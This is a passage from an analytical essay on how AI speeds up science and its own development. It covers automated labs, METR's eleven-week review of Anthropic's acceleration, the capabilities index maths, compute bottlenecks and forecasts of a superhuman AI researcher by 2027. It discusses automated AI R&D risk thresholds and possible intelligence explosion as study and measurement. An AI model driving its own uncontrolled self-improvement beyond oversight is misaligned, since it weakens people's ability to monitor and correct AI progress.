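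Errors make the sequential plan less attractive. If each test had a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one error in seven tests, which could send the search to the wrong part of the range. With 100 parallel tests, a single wrong result would be easy to spot because it would differ from the results at neighbouring doses.

The dye robot could run 100 tests in a row in just over eight hours. Each of the biologist's tests takes about 4,000 times as long. Quick trial and error could therefore make up for poor choices in the dye laboratory, as it can in computing, but the biologist's tests are too slow for that.

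### Simulation, better prediction and more robots

Optimists can reply that better prediction will reduce the number of tests needed. If one in 100 candidates works, finding one takes an average of 100 tests. A model that raised the success rate to one in ten would reduce the average to ten. If each test takes two weeks and the laboratory runs them one at a time, the average search would fall from 200 weeks to 20, even though no single test would be any faster.

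Better prediction can shift the bottleneck to making and testing what was predicted. Researchers have used computers to predict hundreds of thousands of promising materials, according to Berkeley Lab. The lab built the automated A-Lab because finding out whether those materials could be made was slow. Simulation also depends on real measurements, and it will probably replace more experiments on crystals than on patients because scientists understand crystals better.

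Predictions also depend on the available data. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist lacks systematic access to failed experiments, which scientists often don't publish. It may therefore suggest an approach that several laboratories have already tried without success. Self-driving laboratories could help by recording every failure, but only if their owners share the records.

Adding robots would help most with work that involves many short, similar tests. Berkeley Lab says A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. But robots can't make cells grow faster. If a two-week test requires two days of handling and 12 days of growth, even instant handling would shorten it by only 14%. Robots could still run more of these tests at once.

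Automated labs also break down in ordinary ways. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that jammed racks, spilled samples and missing ingredients stop A-Lab at night. The robots can't always recover, so a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button.

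Better engineering will probably solve many of these problems. AI's proposals should also improve, because the published results for Co-Scientist and Robin come from models that are well out of date. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Gemini 2.0 for Co-Scientist, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 for Robin. Automation is therefore likely to advance quickly in chemistry and materials science, where many tests take minutes or hours. It will advance more slowly in medicine, because a drug that works on cells must still go through animal tests and clinical trials.

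### What would count as an autonomous discovery

Adam arguably made autonomous discoveries years ago, but within a narrow problem that people had set. In a stronger demonstration, an AI system would have a well-equipped laboratory, a fixed budget and a year to work in a broad field, such as yeast biology or battery materials. It would have to choose its own questions and, before each experiment, publicly record its prediction and the result that would disprove it. People could refill supplies, repair machines and veto dangerous experiments, but they would have to log everything they did.

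A human team would get the same equipment and budget as the AI. Specialists would then judge the importance of the findings without knowing which came from the AI, taking failed projects into account. At least two outside laboratories would try to repeat the best findings with their own materials and, where possible, a different kind of measurement.

An AI system would make an autonomous discovery if it chose the question itself, specialists did not expect the answer, and outside laboratories confirmed it. If it did this as often as a human team, that would show it could also replace the people who now decide what a laboratory studies.

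## Does AI already speed up its own development?

An AI that gets better at programming can help build its own successor, without the wait for cells to grow that slows lab research. Amodei considers AI's help with its own development the main reason it has advanced so quickly since the summer of 2026. METR, the group that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence of this effect. It concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

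### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best guess is that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that share substantially uncertain. To make these estimates, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use.

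Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts because it thought they could help other developers. Even with the full evidence, METR's staff disagreed on some points, and METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

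Anthropic's public statements understated its speed, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a reason to appear fast. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

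### How the index measures progress

METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models from different years have taken different tests, so the index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Once models score 98% on a benchmark, further improvement barely changes their scores, so the index has to use harder benchmarks. Benchmarks that overlap in difficulty make it possible to compare the oldest models with the newest.

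Epoch AI says that absolute scores on its capabilities index mean nothing by themselves, but a change in their slope over time shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Anthropic's version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

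The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

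The slope has also nearly doubled before. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. New training methods can therefore speed up progress this much without AI doing a large share of the research. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so METR is measuring the recent acceleration against an already fast pace.

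### One larger family of models

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's Opus models in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new family of larger models. If so, part of the jump may have come from a single increase in size, and progress could slow again.

A single jump can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one larger model adds another six points at once. The index rises by 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual rate, then goes back to rising by 15 points a year.

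Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone that this is all that happened. But Anthropic's newer unreleased models have kept improving quickly, and including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope is also 1.63 times as steep afterward. dprkay thinks progress may now be twice as fast, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

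METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. That may still be compatible with a jump in model size. If Anthropic trained its later Opus models with less computing power than its long-term trend would suggest, Mythos could have been much larger than those models and still on the trend. The larger family therefore probably explains part of the acceleration, but the unreleased models make it unlikely to explain all of it.

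### Activity at OpenAI

OpenAI has published data on how much its researchers use AI, which is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up their progress. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

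Researchers also began asking agents for some of the help that colleagues used to give. Fewer researchers came to several teams' office hours for help with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours.

None of this directly measures progress. An agent may spend a day on a fault that an experienced engineer would spot in a minute. Making experiments easier to run also encourages people to try weaker ideas. If a team goes from 100 experiments a month with ten useful results to 300 with fifteen, its activity has tripled but its useful results have grown by half. OpenAI's computing power also grew, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

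Counting lines of code has similar problems. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

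### Faster workers, faster teams and faster progress

AI could make a programmer ten times as fast at writing code without making the team ten times as fast, and the team's models might improve only slightly faster.

AI's effect on even one worker's speed has become hard to measure. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. It then began a larger experiment, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably tell how long each task had taken.

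Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a clearer definition. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy with staff who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

By this definition, work that AI doesn't speed up matters a great deal. If f is the share of the work that becomes s times faster:

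overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a 100-hour project ten times faster and the rest doesn't change. The project then takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

AI can speed up individual researchers more than it speeds up their team. If every researcher proposes changes three times as fast but the same few people must approve them for the main training run, the proposals will pile up.

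Overall progress depends on computing power as well as people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much faster researchers would have to be. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and its software efficiency. If each normally accounts for half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If software normally accounts for two thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

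Researchers also need computing power to test ideas for better software. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, she takes software progress to be two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks about a tenfold gain may be needed today. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

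The two figures agree, but a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with other evidence. If the list of tasks stays the same, staff can't become ten times faster unless AI speeds up more than 90% of their work. At OpenAI in October, agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. The difference could arise because Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI, or because AI does useful work that people would never have had time for, such as trying fifty settings instead of guessing one. Otherwise, staff are overestimating the gain, and METR's estimate may also be too high.

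### When the speed-up compounds

AI could double the speed of research once and then not speed it up any further. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt that can show when this would happen. In it, software progress is proportional to:

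labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45

Suppose that AI does nearly all the research and computing power for experiments is fixed. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. If each copy also becomes twice as productive, research labour quadruples, and progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. To include diminishing returns, we divide this speed by the difficulty of the next improvement.

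Progress accelerates only if each improvement increases research effort by a larger factor than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose the first doubling took 12 months. If each doubling is 1.5 times as difficult as the last, the next two take about eight and six months. If each is 2.5 times as difficult, they take 14 and 16 months.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) applied the same reasoning to his own views. METR's findings convinced him that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought, and that extra labour increases total research effort by more than he had thought. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given amount of effort brings. He argues that anyone who doubts AI caused the recent acceleration should revise that estimate more, because something made progress faster.

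Davidson still thinks the speedup may or may not compound. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Whether computing power will limit it

Extra research labour is of little use without the chips to test the ideas it produces. In the strictest version of this argument, labour can't replace computing power at all, so progress can grow only as fast as the scarcer of the two. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out this version, because progress doubled when labour grew faster but computing power didn't.

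Tadepalli objects that computing power for experiments probably did grow faster. METR says that training computing power didn't cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli could still be right. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that before the final training run of a model, companies also use computing power to test ideas, generate data and train models they never release.

Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to increase their computing power by the same factor. In Greenblatt's model, labour would then account for 55% of the resulting progress and computing power for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% attributes only 44% of the acceleration to AI.

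Tadepalli infers this from what a sensible company would do, since Anthropic hasn't published the figures. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary by a language model, Tadepalli also assumes that each additional unit of computing power costs the same. If each unit costs more than the last, a company buys less, and AI deserves more of the credit. But AI's share would reach 80% only if the price rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

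If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's evidence against a strict limit is much weaker, because the doubling happened with extra computing power. The doubling would also be harder to repeat, since a company needs money and time to add chips, while better software can multiply the number of AI researchers within weeks.

OpenAI's researchers seem to always have a use for more computing power. In August, the company restricted where they could run its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

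Some improvements also show their value only in large models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a design that reduces a language model's memory use. Its benefits weren't obvious when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became crucial as models grew. Agents that ran thousands of small experiments could easily overlook an idea like this. Epoch AI thinks a handful of such changes may account for much of the measured progress in software. If so, automated researchers would still need ever larger training runs.

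METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But according to Globaia, METR changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and may have missed something. A limit could therefore appear after the first large gains, which Davidson has always considered the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

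Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project combined METR's two main estimates and concluded that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The 1.7 estimate puts the speed-up five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

They then used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive:

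| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

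Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they aren't independent. Several methods use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so a single mistake could affect most of the table. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. All but the last method continue recent trends without allowing for extra acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late if the trends are real.

In the last method, the forecasters use the model to simulate many possible futures, each with different assumptions about matters such as computing power and research judgement, and keep only those that match METR's estimate. This treats 1.7 as if it were known. Applying the same calculation to METR's plausible range gives a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4, and Tadepalli's 44% share would give about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which pushed the forecast later.

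In the median filtered future, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. Tests of judgement don't support that. Fable 5 was worse than people at choosing between research proposals, and Epoch AI would not have accepted any model's work from an employee. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but these results are a reason to give the February date less weight than the others.

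The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters draw weaker conclusions. Davidson now expects AI research to be automated sooner but is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that progress will then keep accelerating. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later than theirs. OpenAI's target for its automated researcher is March 2028.

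METR's estimate surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. A surprising result should change a forecast, but it is also more likely to contain a mistake than one that fits earlier evidence. Mowshowitz sees less reason for doubt, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

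Another objection is that the index may measure the wrong kind of progress. METR itself says the acceleration could apply only to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI similarly warned that the 2024 acceleration might not have extended to work that is hard to verify. Agents' failures on open-ended projects are a reason to take both warnings seriously.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI speeds up work at leading companies, and probably also progress on checkable tasks. For a SAR to arrive in 2027, the acceleration would have to continue and, within about a year, models would have to get much better at choosing experiments.

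### What to measure in 2027

New index scores will help show how much of the acceleration came from the jump to the larger Mythos models. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the acceleration. If models similar in size to Mythos improve at close to 15 points a year, most of the acceleration came from the jump. If they continue at about 29, the faster pace is real, and a rate that keeps rising would be the best sign that the speed-up is compounding. The fits with and without a jump differ by only a few points a year, so one or two new models won't be enough to tell which is right.

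Companies could settle much of the dispute about computing power by publishing how much of it they use for experiments, separately from final training runs. If progress kept accelerating while computing power for experiments grew at its old rate, Tadepalli's explanation would look much weaker. If progress slowed whenever chips ran short, more AI labour alone would probably not cause an intelligence explosion.

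Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new leading model for capabilities research, and it could measure the gain in productivity when the wait ends. It could give the model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, while the others keep the older one for another month. An outside evaluator could then count how many of each group's improvements still worked when tested on a large model. Both groups would still have AI, so they would have less reason to refuse than the developers in METR's experiment. However, the experiment would measure only what the newest model adds.

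Research judgement needs a separate test, because benchmark scores could keep rising even if judgement did not improve. Evaluators could repeat the shadow evaluations every few months with each company's best internal model and enough papers to detect a trend. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that agents should soon choose and complete projects as well as good human researchers do. If the best internal models still fail most of these projects in late 2027, that forecast will have been too early, regardless of the index's value.
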